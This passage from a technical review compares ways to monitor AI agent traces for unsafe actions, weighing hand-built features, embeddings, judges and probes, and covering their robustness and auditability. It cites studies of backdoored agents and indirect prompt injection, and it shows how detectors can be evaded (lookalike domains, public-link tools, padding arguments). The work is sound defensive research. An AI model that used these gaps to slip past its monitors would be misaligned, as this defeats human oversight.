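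Regularisation works well when safe and unsafe traces differ along directions with a lot of variation, but it can hide a subtle difference. In this example, it shrinks the fit along the 140 weaker directions to 9% of its unpenalised size. If two emails differ only in their recipient, as in sessions A and B, the useful signal may well lie in one of those directions.

In Zavrak's test with few labels, the AUROC on RAS-Eval kept rising well beyond the first 10% of labels, reaching 0.827 with 25% and 0.944 with all of them. Zavrak concludes that 10% of the labels is enough for roughly 85% to 96% of the full AUROC, depending on the dataset. These percentages overstate the early results because random guessing already scores 0.5. If we count only the AUROC above 0.5, the classifier reached 68% of its full performance on RAS-Eval with 10% of the labels, and 58% on ATBench.

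Sequeira and Iqbal provide the closest test of whether simpler methods win with little data. They compared their rules with the 17-feature XGBoost classifier described earlier, using two datasets. The smaller has 126 benign traces across seven agents, and the larger has 3,299.

| Dataset | Version | Benign traces allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Smaller | XGBoost | 69.1% | 91.2% |
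| Larger | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| Larger | XGBoost | 96.4% | 96.8% |

XGBoost did much worse on the smaller dataset, even though its training data also included a tenth of the larger one. The shopping agent had only 11 benign traces, of which XGBoost allowed 36.4% and the rules allowed 72.7%. XGBoost evidently overfit despite having only 17 features.

The rules also relied more on a pretrained model. Both versions send undecided actions to an LLM judge, and on the larger dataset the rules sent 31.0% of actions while XGBoost sent 3.1%. If the pattern was similar on the smaller dataset, the judge may account for some of the rules' lead there. The comparison shows that a method with less to learn can win when data is scarce, but not that hand-built features beat pretrained ones.

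Judges are strong competitors here because they need few labels or none. On the larger dataset, the judge alone allowed 98.0% of benign traces and blocked 95.4% of attacks, about the same as the full system with XGBoost. However, this took a carefully tuned prompt. With a basic prompt, the judge allowed only 82.0% of benign traces and blocked 75.5% of attacks. King and colleagues also found that adding 14 labelled sessions to the prompt raised Qwen3-235B's AUROC from 0.747 to 0.829, although none of the 14 came from the kind of attack in the test. XGBoost, trained on far more labelled sessions, scored 0.850. A shortage of labels is therefore a reason to avoid training a large classifier on embeddings, but not to avoid pretrained models altogether.

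### An exact value matters

As with the emails in sessions A and B, two tool calls that differ by one digit or one domain tend to have similar embeddings, even if that difference makes one of them unsafe.

*SemanticALLI* (2026) describes an agent system that reuses earlier work when a similar request arrives. The requests "Show DDA Revenue by channel" and "Show GA4 Revenue by channel" need different calculations, but their embeddings have a cosine similarity of about 0.96, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. If the system relied on similarity alone, it would reuse the wrong result. Checking that both requests contain the same metric name prevents this.

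Encoders also represent numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 1,000 financial questions, such as which stocks have a price-to-earnings ratio above 200. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the number, and an encoder passed if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, average accuracy was 54%, and guessing would give 50%. MiniLM-L6, the encoder in Zavrak's detector, scored 50.6% on whole numbers up to 999. Larger encoders did better on some formats. NV-Embed-v2 scored 74.2% on decimals such as 0.8, but only 49.1% on four-digit whole numbers.

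These questions closely resemble checking a payment limit, but a safety classifier does not have to rely on distances between embeddings. A trained classifier might be able to find the amount somewhere in the vector. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested a version of this idea with phrases such as "5 meters". It measured how well the order of distances between embeddings matched the order of the real differences, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. The average for 24 encoders was 0.33. Training a linear model to give more weight to useful coordinates raised it only to 0.36, and no encoder scored above 0.52. The distances seemed to reflect the characters in the numbers more than the quantities. Two popular encoders placed 2.5 closer to 7.5 than to 3.

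That is fairly strong evidence that distance is not the only problem. But the linear model had to estimate the difference between any two measurements. A safety classifier might only need to know whether an amount is above €500, which the experiment doesn't test.

Negation causes similar trouble for encoders. In an example from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the embedding of a correct answer was very close to the embedding of its negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) tries to fix this weakness, but such fixes are likely to make dense retrieval generalize less well, judging by the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026). Negation hardly favours hand-built features, though, because they can mishandle it too. If a user writes "email the files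 to Lena, but don't copy in Omar", a feature that looks for the recipient's name in the request would find Omar and treat him as approved.

The evidence from agents is indirect. Zavrak's embeddings had low recall on attacks that changed only the arguments, as one would expect if exact values are hard to recover from embeddings. But this doesn't show that a hand-built check would have done better.

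Work on search suggests that embeddings keep some information about exact strings. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) compared embeddings with BM25, a word-matching score related to TF-IDF, at finding the right code file. Embeddings led by 0.217 for queries that shared mostly common words with the right file, but by only 0.050 for queries that shared the rarest words. A version of BM25 that searched whole files beat embeddings by 0.046 on the rare-word queries. The pattern was weak for individual queries, and a preregistered test on new code was inconclusive. Replacing the rarest shared words with made-up strings made both methods worse, so the embeddings must have been using those words to some extent.

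Exact matching can fail when one thing has several names. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out that embeddings can link "OKC" to "Oklahoma City", which methods based on shared characters can't. Those methods are better at linking "Montegomery" to "Montgomery". Taking 30 candidates from each approach worked better than taking 30 from embeddings alone, but on average no better than taking 60 from embeddings.

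Whether a check should tolerate spelling differences depends on its purpose. Tolerance helps a company find records that refer to the same customer, but it is risky when checking whether a recipient is on an approved list, because an attacker could register northc0.example, with a zero, to imitate northco.example. An exact comparison rejects that address, while any method based on similarity may treat it as nearly correct.

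### The evidence is numeric

Some evidence about agents is numeric from the start, such as durations, counts and sizes. In 2022, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux found that tree ensembles still beat deep networks on typical medium-sized tables. This was a good reason to use XGBoost with hand-built features, but newer models have weakened that reason.

*TabArena* (2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets. It found that some newer deep networks, and pretrained models designed for small tables, matched or beat gradient-boosted trees such as XGBoost. According to *Position* (2026), 30 of the 51 datasets involve choosing between two classes, as a safety classifier does when it labels an action safe or unsafe.

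TabPFN is one of these pretrained tabular models. It takes labelled and unlabelled rows together and predicts the missing labels in one pass, without further training. The first version handled up to 1,000 rows and 100 columns, while *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports results for tables with up to 100,000 rows and 2,000 columns. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that its strongest version leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena. A 200-point lead in Elo, a rating system from chess, corresponds to winning about 76% of comparisons. In *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the strongest version won 79% of comparisons against AutoGluon 1.6, which combines many models. TabPFN's developers produced all these figures themselves.

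TabPFN, a pretrained model, can replace XGBoost, but it still needs hand-built features. Its input is a table, so someone has to decide which columns to compute from a trace.

King and colleagues tested hand-built features and language models on agent data. They computed 86 features, of which 57 describe system calls and 29 describe the user's prompt, the list of tools and the agent's transcript. Most are structural, such as the number of files opened or the ratio of writes to reads. The features include the number of outside network addresses the agent contacted, but not the addresses themselves. The language models read text versions of the same evidence, with the system calls condensed into a short structured summary.

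The table gives AUROCs averaged over seven tests, each on a family of attacks missing from the training data.

| Detector | Agent's records | System calls | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on features | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN on features | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Neural network on features, no pretraining | 0.721 | 0.629 | 0.664 |
| Qwen3-235B judge with 14 examples | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
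| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |

On the agent's own records, which are closest to the traces discussed so far, no approach clearly wins. King and colleagues found that fine-tuned language models that read the full transcript did about as well as XGBoost with 29 simple features. In Zavrak's result, by contrast, embeddings beat structural features by a wide margin. The two results don't contradict each other, because King and colleagues used more features, different attacks and no sentence embeddings. Their result shows that structural features can perform about as well as pretrained models on some agent data.

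With both sources of evidence, XGBoost, TabPFN and the judge scored too close together to rank, given standard errors of 0.05 to 0.07. The network without pretraining scored well below them. King and colleagues attribute this to features with a few extreme values, which such networks tend to handle badly. The older finding about trees and deep networks therefore holds for this network but not for TabPFN.

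The fine-tuned language models scored highest, especially on system calls. They may have benefited from details in the text, such as file names, that the numeric features leave out. They also depended on a hand-designed summary. King and colleagues tried four neural networks on the raw sequence of system calls, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.517 to 0.578. BERT, an older pretrained text model, scored 0.836 after fine-tuning on the summary. The best results on numeric evidence thus combined a hand-designed summary with a pretrained model, so they are difficult to count as a win for either approach.

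### The parallel with malware detection

Malware researchers have compared engineered features with raw data for much longer. EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, provides expert-designed features, such as values from file headers. In the 2018 paper that introduced it, Anderson and Roth reported that a tree ensemble using these features did slightly better than MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021) describes the second release, which covers a million files and has a harder test set.

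MalConv's defeat in this comparison is weak evidence about embeddings or language models, because MalConv learned from labelled files alone, without pretraining. In that respect it resembles the networks that King and colleagues trained on raw system calls.

Engineered features are still in use in malware detection. *EMBER2024* (2025) covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and comes with an updated feature set. The additions include digital signatures, file parser warnings and 76 text patterns (*Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, 2026). A tree ensemble on these features catches 94.48% of malicious files with a false positive rate of 1%. Its performance drops substantially on 6,315 malicious files that initially evaded every antivirus product run by the VirusTotal scanning service. Without results from a raw-byte or pretrained model on the same files, it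 is unclear whether the drop comes from the features or these files are hard for any detector.

Engineered features suit malware detection better than agent monitoring because Windows programs follow a fixed format. A parser can find the same field in every file, while tool arguments vary from one tool to the next and often contain free text. Malware detection is therefore a closer parallel to monitoring system calls than to monitoring emails or user instructions. Malware researchers also have millions of labelled files, so a shortage of labels can't explain why their features succeed.

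## What happens when the agent's model, tools or data source change

Unlike Windows programs, which follow a fixed format, an agent's traces can change suddenly if the operator switches to another language model, connects a new tool or lets a different department use the agent. A classifier trained on the old traces can then fail even though nobody has altered it.

### Three kinds of change

A new agent model may do the same task differently. In session A, it might read all three files with one call, reducing the session from five calls to three. Transition entropy would fall from 1.5 bits to 1 and repetition from 0.4 to 0, although the same files would still go to Omar. The outside-recipient feature would still equal 1. The pooled embedding would change, because models word their arguments differently and because the email would be one of three steps in the average instead of one of five.

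A new tool changes the schema. Suppose the company adds share_file, which creates a public link to a file. The call has no recipient, so the outside-recipient feature has nothing to check until somebody writes a rule for links. A sentence encoder can turn the call into a vector without new code, but if the training traces don't show whether the company allows public links, the classifier has to extrapolate from similar calls.

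New data changes what safe and unsafe sessions look like. If the sales department starts using the agent, most of its permitted emails will go to customers. The outside-recipient feature will still be correct, but it will equal 1 in most safe sessions. A classifier that uses embeddings may have the same problem if it has learned that northco.example tends to appear in safe traces. The sales team's vocabulary may also shift the embeddings in ways unrelated to safety.

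### Shifted values and reversed signals

Sometimes a change only shifts a feature's values. Suppose safe sessions last 20 seconds on average and unsafe ones 30, both with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, and a classifier flags anything over 25. If a slower model adds 20 seconds to every session, the classifier flags them all. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions, its accuracy drops from 99% to 50%. The AUROC stays the same because the sessions keep their order, and raising the threshold to 45 seconds restores the accuracy. The operator needs only safe traces to measure the shift.

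A change can also reverse the relationship between session length and safety. If the new model's unsafe sessions are shorter than its safe ones, no threshold for "too long" will work. The operator needs labelled traces of both safe and unsafe sessions to detect this reversal.

If a new model's writing style moves every embedding x by the same vector v, a linear classifier's score w·x + b changes by w·v on every trace. A new threshold corrects that, but it does not help if the direction w no longer separates safe from unsafe traces.

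### Sanna's test on six agent models

Sanna measured what happens when the agent model changes, using 1,198 traces from six models: OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS 120B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. The agents worked on 100 tasks in web research, data analysis, coding and planning. In half of the traces, a backdoor made the agent or one of its tools try to leak data. Some backdoors were malicious examples in the agent's instructions, and others were tools that secretly copied whatever they accessed.

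The 51 hand-built features cover timing (10), sequence (15), tool use (12) and data flow (14). For each agent model, Sanna trained a random forest on 160 traces and tested it on 40 traces from each model, which gave 36 combinations of training and test models.

| Training | Accuracy on the model in the training data | Accuracy on the other models |
|---|---|---|
| One agent model | 92.7% | 49.2% |
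| Majority vote of the six detectors | 62.8% overall | – |
| All six models together | 89.8% | – |
| All six, with the model's name as an extra feature | 90.6% | – |

Half of the test traces were benign, so 49.2% is no better than guessing. No detector exceeded 54.0% on a model it had not trained on.

Training on all six models largely solves the problem for those six. It does not show that the detector would work on a seventh, because Sanna did not train on five models and test on the sixth. There is also little evidence that the model's name helps, since the gain from 89.8% to 90.6% amounts to about two traces out of about 240 across the test sets.

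Sanna attributes the failure to timing. To measure how much each feature varied between the six models, Sanna divided its standard deviation across them by its mean. This ratio was at least 0.8 for 5 of the 10 timing features, but for none of the 15 sequence features and only 3 of the other 26.

This explanation is plausible, but Sanna did not test it by removing the timing features and retraining. The most variable feature listed was a count of sensitive keywords, not a timing feature. The agents also ran on different providers' hardware, so a busy server could cause a slow response as easily as the model itself. In that case the detector could fail when a provider upgrades its machines, even if the model stays the same.

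The stable features may not be much use either. Four of them, including the number of dependencies between steps, had a variation of exactly 0.000 across the six models. Different models are unlikely to match that closely, so the code may have returned the same value for every trace, which would make these features useless for detecting backdoors. Even a feature that varies within each model and has the same average across models can fail to separate safe traces from unsafe ones.

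Sanna's rule for admitting backdoor traces, described earlier, favours these features, but perhaps only slightly. The rule requires only two features to deviate far enough to count. If the 51 features were normally distributed, even a benign trace would have about 16 that did, so the rule would probably admit most attacks.

The best single feature for each model separated the classes only weakly, with means 0.18 to 0.33 standard deviations apart. For normally distributed values, 0.33 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.59. This is puzzling because Sanna also reports that agents with poisoned instructions read 12.3 files on average, compared with 2.1 for benign agents, which would normally be a strong signal. Someone should replicate the 92.7% result before relying on it.

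The cross-model results are accuracies, so they don't show whether the features' values shifted or their signals reversed. If the values only shifted, some safe traces from the new model might be enough to fix the detector. The study is good evidence that a detector trained on one agent model can fail on another, but Sanna didn't test embeddings, so it isn't evidence that they would have done better.

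### Detectors that trained on several agent models

Structural features did much better in *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether a classifier can predict an agent's success before the agent finishes a task. The classifier used behavioural features such as counts, repeated actions and error messages, along with TF-IDF text features and comparisons with a reference solution. In the main test, 16 language models attempted 500 programming tasks. Shi, Sun and colleagues held out each model in turn and trained a tree ensemble on attempts by the other 15.

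The classifier stopped 34.8% of the held-out runs early and predicted their outcomes with 95.0% accuracy. Without the behavioural features, it stopped only 23.4% early, at almost the same accuracy. Removing the text features (word counts) made little difference. The behavioural features therefore carried over to new models and contributed more than the text features did.

Several differences from Sanna's experiment could explain this. The classifier saw 15 models in training instead of one, and all 16 models used the same scaffold, the software that gives the model its prompts and tools and runs its actions. Shi and colleagues also measured time in steps, so server speed could not affect it. Their task was easier in one respect, because other models had already attempted the same 500 tasks and the classifier could learn which ones were hard. Their classifier also predicted success rather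 than safety.

A second test, on 89 command-line tasks, measured the effects of a new model and a new scaffold separately. Shi and colleagues trained the classifier either without any traces from the tested agent's model or without any from its scaffold. At a confidence threshold of 0.90, the classifier saved 25.4% of steps when the model was new but only 7.0% when the scaffold was new. The paper compares 25.4% with 17.7%, which understates the difference because the second figure uses a looser threshold of 0.85.

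Much of this loss came from lower confidence. With a new scaffold, the classifier predicted failure for 5.1% of runs instead of 19.3%, and 93.3% of those predictions were right. Its predictions of success were less reliable. At the 0.85 threshold, 81.8% of them were right with a new model and 69.0% with a new scaffold. An operator who replaces the scaffold but keeps the same model should therefore retest the classifier.

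A fine-tuned language model also carried over well to a new agent model in *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 31,264 traces from six agent models and looked for faults such as ignoring errors or writing to an outside system too early. Their detector, a fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, had an F1 of 0.793 on traces from gpt-oss-20B when its training data included traces from that model, and 0.767 when it didn't. This test had only 73 faulty traces, so the difference could easily be chance.

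Before training this detector, Liu and colleagues used hand-written code to convert all traces to one format and standardise the descriptions of each model's tools and actions. This helped the detector by removing some of the differences that a new model would normally bring. The tasks for all six agents also came from the same benchmark. The labels came from a language model, although they matched human judgements on 280 of 300 traces.

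Probes on the agent's own activations have a more basic problem, because a new agent model may produce vectors of a different length. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used a detector that measures how far an agent's activations are from the average of successful runs. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers per activation vector and Mistral-24B has 5,120, so one model's average can't serve as a reference for the other. Even if the vectors had the same length, their coordinates would not have the same meaning.

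Five successful runs were enough to build a stable new reference for Llama, but a weak agent may not produce even five. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, succeeded in 3 of 50 airline tasks. An operator can avoid this problem by having a separate, fixed model read every agent's trace and attaching the probe to that model. But the probe, like an embedding, then has to handle text from a new agent that writes differently.

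None of these studies compares hand-built features with embeddings on the same unsafe traces after a change of agent model.

### New tools

*Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several kinds of classifier on tools missing from the training data. The tools behave normally while the agent tries them out and cause harm only when the final call contains a particular combination of arguments. Each unsafe case has a safe counterpart with the same task and tool. The classifier sees a summary of three trial calls and the proposed final call, then decides whether to let that call run.

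The main dataset has 1,970 cases. The new tools come from two other collections, with 9,216 cases in all.

| Classifier | Familiar tools: unsafe calls accepted | Familiar tools: safe calls rejected | New tools: unsafe calls accepted | New tools: safe calls rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Guard (fine-tuned LLM) | 4.2% | 5.0% | 2.4% | 25.5% |
| TF-IDF with logistic regression | 9.1% | 17.7% | 1.6% | 31.0% |
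| BERT | 8.0% | 48.1% | 73.3% | 2.7% |
| Tree ensemble on ten numeric features | 43.8% | 36.3% | 26.8% | 26.0% |

VISTA-Guard's lead over TF-IDF in balanced accuracy shrank from about 9 points on familiar tools to about 2 on new ones, so most of the benefit of the larger pretrained model disappeared. The figures for familiar tools are for VISTA-Guard's best version, which uses Mistral-7B.

Pretraining alone gave no protection against a change of tools. BERT rejected nearly half of the safe calls to familiar tools but accepted almost three-quarters of the unsafe calls to new ones. Its scores had evidently shifted towards the "safe" side of the threshold. The published rates don't show whether a new threshold would have fixed this.

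The ten numeric features were the weakest input on familiar tools but did better on new ones, so the second dataset may be easier in some ways. That dataset also had new tasks and a new way of writing cases, so the experiment can't show how much of each change in performance came from the new tools. The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare hand-built and pretrained representations, because the summary given to VISTA-Guard, TF-IDF and BERT already contained hand-built counts of warnings and inconsistencies.

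### New sources of data

A random split can hide the effect of new data, as it did for Zavrak's tasks and for agent skills from unseen sources. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured this effect for probes that detect malicious text. The benchmark has about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary questions and instructions hidden in emails or tool results. Most samples are single prompts, not traces, and the labels show whether an attack is present, not whether an agent obeyed it.

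Fomin's probes on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 when all the datasets contributed to training, but 0.912 when each dataset was left out in turn and used for testing. Across four language models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. Accuracy on individual datasets fell by 1.2 to 25.4 points, with the largest drop from 94.5% to 69.1%.

Part of the drop may come from differences in the classifiers' best thresholds, which varied widely. The 0.912 is calculated from the pooled scores of several classifiers, each trained with a different dataset left out. A safe sample scored by one classifier can therefore get a higher score than an unsafe sample scored by another, even if each classifier ranks its own samples well.

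Six of the datasets contain only malicious samples and five only benign ones, so a classifier can label those samples correctly by recognising their source, without learning what makes a sample malicious. A classifier trained to identify the source was right 96.6% of the time. For example, if every email in the training data came from a harmless archive, a probe could learn that emails are safe.

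Fomin looked for such shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one text. The network learns to rebuild the original vector from that list, and researchers hope that each feature will match a recognisable concept.

Fomin trained a linear classifier on these features and checked how much each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing:

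retention = the lowest value of (weight without dataset i / weight with all datasets)

A feature counted as a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 44% were on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. The definition is also strict, because a feature counts as a shortcut if leaving out any one of the 18 datasets reduces its weight by half or more.

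Removing the 14 shortcut features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcut features caused the loss. Removing the directions that best identified the datasets made the probes 1.75 points worse, which suggests that information about the source overlaps with information about safety. None of the seven remedies tested closed the gap.

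Guard models can also fail because their training data often consists of chats, not agent traces. *AgentDoG* found that the guard model ShieldGemma had a recall below 10% on agent traces. Fomin compared detectors on indirect attacks, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an agent will read.

| Detector | Indirect attacks flagged | Benign samples flagged |
|---|---|---|
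| PromptGuard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Probe, threshold 0.9 | 53.1% | 3.7% |
| Probe, threshold 0.5 | 66.7% | 6.8% |

The probe did better than LlamaGuard at a similar false positive rate without training on the test dataset, though its training data included other datasets of indirect attacks. The judge's result depended mostly on its prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, detection ranged from 11% to 93%, but the prompt that caught 93% also flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset.

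*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes a smaller but similar drop for Llama-Guard-3-8B. The model flagged 85% of violations in a curated set and 54% of planted instructions in AgentDojo, with a false-alarm rate of about 10% on each. Guard models of this kind screen for harmful content, and there is no such content in an instruction to email three business files to Omar.

Simple hand-built features can also fail on new data. Naagarajan and Streif tested whether the length of a conversation predicts that a customer-service agent will fail. The AUROC was 0.740 for an airline, where failing agents tended to work longer before giving up, but 0.456 for a shop, where failing runs were slightly shorter. A rule that flags long conversations would therefore help at the airline but do slightly worse than chance at the shop.

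They also changed the language model that played the customer while keeping the agent the same. The detectors measured how far each run was from successful runs, using either embeddings of the agent's messages or the agent's activations.

| Detector | Customer played by GPT-4o | Customer played by Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Text embedding | 0.805 | 0.547 |
| Agent's activations | 0.781 | 0.810 |

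The embedding covered only the agent's side of the conversation, so the new customer model must have affected it through the agent's replies. Naagarajan and Streif built a new reference from successful runs for each customer model, and this recalibration did not prevent the drop. But the two datasets contain only 21 and 13 successful runs, so these AUROCs are imprecise. Mixing airline and shop conversations also seems to have hurt the embedding, which scored 0.745 on airline conversations alone with the second customer model.

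### What is likely to carry over

Hand-built features and pretrained representations keep working after a change only if what they measure is still related to the harm. A check for permission to send a file depends on the company's rules, so it should work with a new agent model as long as the log still records the recipient. A limit on session length may not, because it depends on how one model worked on one provider's servers. An embedding-based classifier may keep working if it learned something about data leaving the company, but may not if it learned only how a particular model writes emails.

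Training a classifier on several agent models and data sources makes patterns that hold for only some of them less useful, but the operator still has to test the classifier on a model or source that wasn't in the training data. Attackers can also change their behaviour to avoid whatever the classifier measures.

Permission checks are more vulnerable to changes in the company than in the agent. If the sales department gets approval to email customers and nobody updates the permission list, the check will start blocking legitimate work. Sequeira and Iqbal's trained system made a similar mistake on the older tasks described earlier, where users often had the agent take payment details from a file.

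## What an auditor can check in each kind of classifier

How much hand-built features help an auditor depends on the classifier that uses them and on what the auditor wants to check. For example, when a written rule blocks the sales department's emails because of an outdated permission list, someone can find and correct the cause in minutes. If a classifier that scores an embedding blocks the emails instead, the same person may be unable to tell whether the recipient, the wording or the length of the email led to the block.

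### Five tests

Auditability covers several different abilities, which five tests can separate:

1. Reproduce a decision. Does the stored trace of session A get the same score again?
2. Name its cause. Which facts in the trace produced the score?
3. Predict the effect of a change. What would the score have been if the email had gone to Lena?
4. Find what is not covered. Which harmful sessions would the classifier miss?
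5. Contest an error. If the flag was wrong, can the person affected point to the mistake and get it corrected?

| Classifier | Reproduce | Name the cause | Predict a change | Find gaps | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Yes | The condition that was met | By reading | Read the rules | Correct the input or the rule |
| Additive model | Yes | Exact share of each feature | By adding | Read the feature list | Correct a value or a weight |
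| Tree ensemble on hand-built features | Yes | Approximate shares | By rerunning | The feature list shows some gaps | Correct a value and rerun |
| Embedding classifier | With the same encoder | Similar traces, edited reruns | By rerunning | By testing | Add examples and retrain |
| Probe | With the same model and prompt | Named internal features, of uncertain accuracy | By rerunning | By testing | Add examples and retrain |
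| LLM judge | Not guaranteed | A written reason, of uncertain accuracy | By rerunning | By testing | Supply facts or edit the prompt |

To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs more than the trace. For a rule on outside recipients, the auditor also needs the list of company domains from the day of the decision, which operators can easily overwrite. An LLM judge's decisions are harder to reproduce because the provider may update or withdraw the model, and its verdicts can vary between runs. Verdicts can also change with the form of the question. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge often gave one of two answers the higher score but chose the other in a direct comparison.

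Hand-built features have their clearest advantage on the fourth test. An auditor who finds a safe and an unsafe trace with identical feature values, like sessions A and B with structural features, has proved the classifier can't tell them apart. An embedding has no readable list of what it encodes, so the auditor has to search for gaps with test cases and can never be sure of finding them all.

### An additive model of sessions A and B

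An additive model computes its score by adding one term per feature. The weights in this example are invented:

log-odds = −6 + 3 × (recipient outside the company) + 2.5 × (file text in the message) + 0.2 × (number of file reads)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the session is unsafe, so p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

| Term | Session A | Session B |
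|---|---|---|
| Constant | −6 | −6 |
| Recipient outside the company | +3 | 0 |
| File text in the message | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Three file reads | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Log-odds | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Probability | 0.52 | 0.05 |

The recipient accounts for the whole difference between the sessions. An outside address adds 3 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20.

If the operator flags every session with a probability above 0.5, the auditor can find several faults with arithmetic alone. Session A was flagged after three file reads, but with two its log-odds would have been −0.1 and the classifier would have missed the leak. An agent that reads 18 files and emails their text to a colleague has log-odds of −6 + 2.5 + 3.6 = 0.1, so the classifier would flag a permitted summary of 18 reports. If the agent instead creates a public link with share_file after three reads, none of the email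 terms applies. The log-odds are then −5.4, a probability of about 0.005, even though anyone could open the file.

The weights show exactly what the model computes, but not what causes harm. If nearly every training session with many file reads also had file text in its email, the training data provides little information about how much weight each feature should get. Training could even give file reads a negative weight, which would not mean that reading more files makes a session safer.

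### Monotone constraints and explainable boosting

A developer can rule out some unreasonable behaviour before training. A monotone constraint requires that the score never fall when a chosen feature rises and the others stay the same. In an additive model, this means a weight of zero or more. XGBoost can enforce the same constraint on tree ensembles, which might otherwise score four file reads as safer than three because a few safe training sessions happened to have four. If the constraint covers the feature for outside recipients, the auditor knows that changing a recipient from inside to outside can't lower the score of any trace, including untested ones.

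The guarantee covers how the score responds to feature values, but it doesn't prevent an attacker from changing those values. Suppose a constraint makes a classifier's score rise with the share of arguments that come from untrusted sources. An attacker may still be able to lower that share, and with it the score, by having the agent add harmless arguments from trusted sources.

An explainable boosting machine keeps the additive form but replaces each weight with a learned curve:

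log-odds = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Training builds each curve fᵢ from many small trees that use only one feature. The curve for file reads might stay flat up to ten reads and then rise, which a single weight can't express. The optional terms fᵢⱼ cover pairs of features. In the invented model above, an outside recipient adds 3 even if the email contains only a greeting. A pair term could add more when the email also contains file text.

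An auditor can plot every curve and read off each feature's exact contribution. Pairs of features make this harder, since 16 features form 120 pairs, so developers usually keep only a few. None of the agent studies described so far trained such a model, so they don't show whether it would be less accurate than an ordinary tree ensemble.

### What named features do not explain

A large tree ensemble is too big to read, even if its features have names. An ensemble of 500 trees, each up to six splits deep, can have 500 × 64 = 32,000 leaves, and its score is the sum of 500 leaf values, one from each tree. The auditor can still change one feature and rerun the model. If the features are all yes-or-no and there are few enough of them, the auditor can check every possible input. The 11 checks in one version of Agent-Sentry allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. Features such as duration have too many values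 to check exhaustively.

Developers often explain tree ensembles with SHAP values, which divide a score among the features. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. With n features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. This is the average change in the output when feature i becomes known, over all the orders in which the features could become known. The values add up to the difference between the trace's score and the average score.

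Correlated features can make SHAP values misleading. Suppose a model's score is 3 × O, where O = 1 for an outside recipient, and half of the training emails go outside. A second feature, D, is 1 when the recipient is missing from the staff directory. The model ignores D, but D equals O in every training trace. Session A has O = D = 1, so its score is 3 and the average is 1.5. Learning D alone reveals O, which raises the expected score from 1.5 to 3. One version of SHAP therefore gives

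φ(D) = ½ × (3 − 1.5) + ½ × (3 − 3) = 0.75

and the same value for O. An auditor might conclude that adding Omar to the directory would lower the score, but it would change nothing.

Another version fills in unknown features independently of the known ones and correctly gives 1.5 to O and 0 to D. To do so, it scores imaginary emails to colleagues who are missing from the directory, which never occurred in training. A large tree ensemble can give almost any score to such inputs, and those scores affect the explanation. A ranking of features over a whole dataset, like the one in the IBM study, indicates even less about a single decision.

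A feature can also be clear and still be a poor proxy for harm. The outside-recipient feature is a poor proxy for a sales team, for example, because the team writes to customers. When the classifier blocks one of those emails, the auditor can see why, but there is no input error to correct. The company has to change the rule or add a feature for approved customers.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

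SHAP explains a model after training. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that for decisions such as bail or medical treatment, developers should instead build models that people can read directly. She lists additivity and monotonicity among the constraints that can make a model interpretable.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate. When data has a clear structure and meaningful features, she argues, simple and complex classifiers often perform about equally well. On a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the models helped more than changing the algorithm, because it let the team correct the data and find false assumptions.

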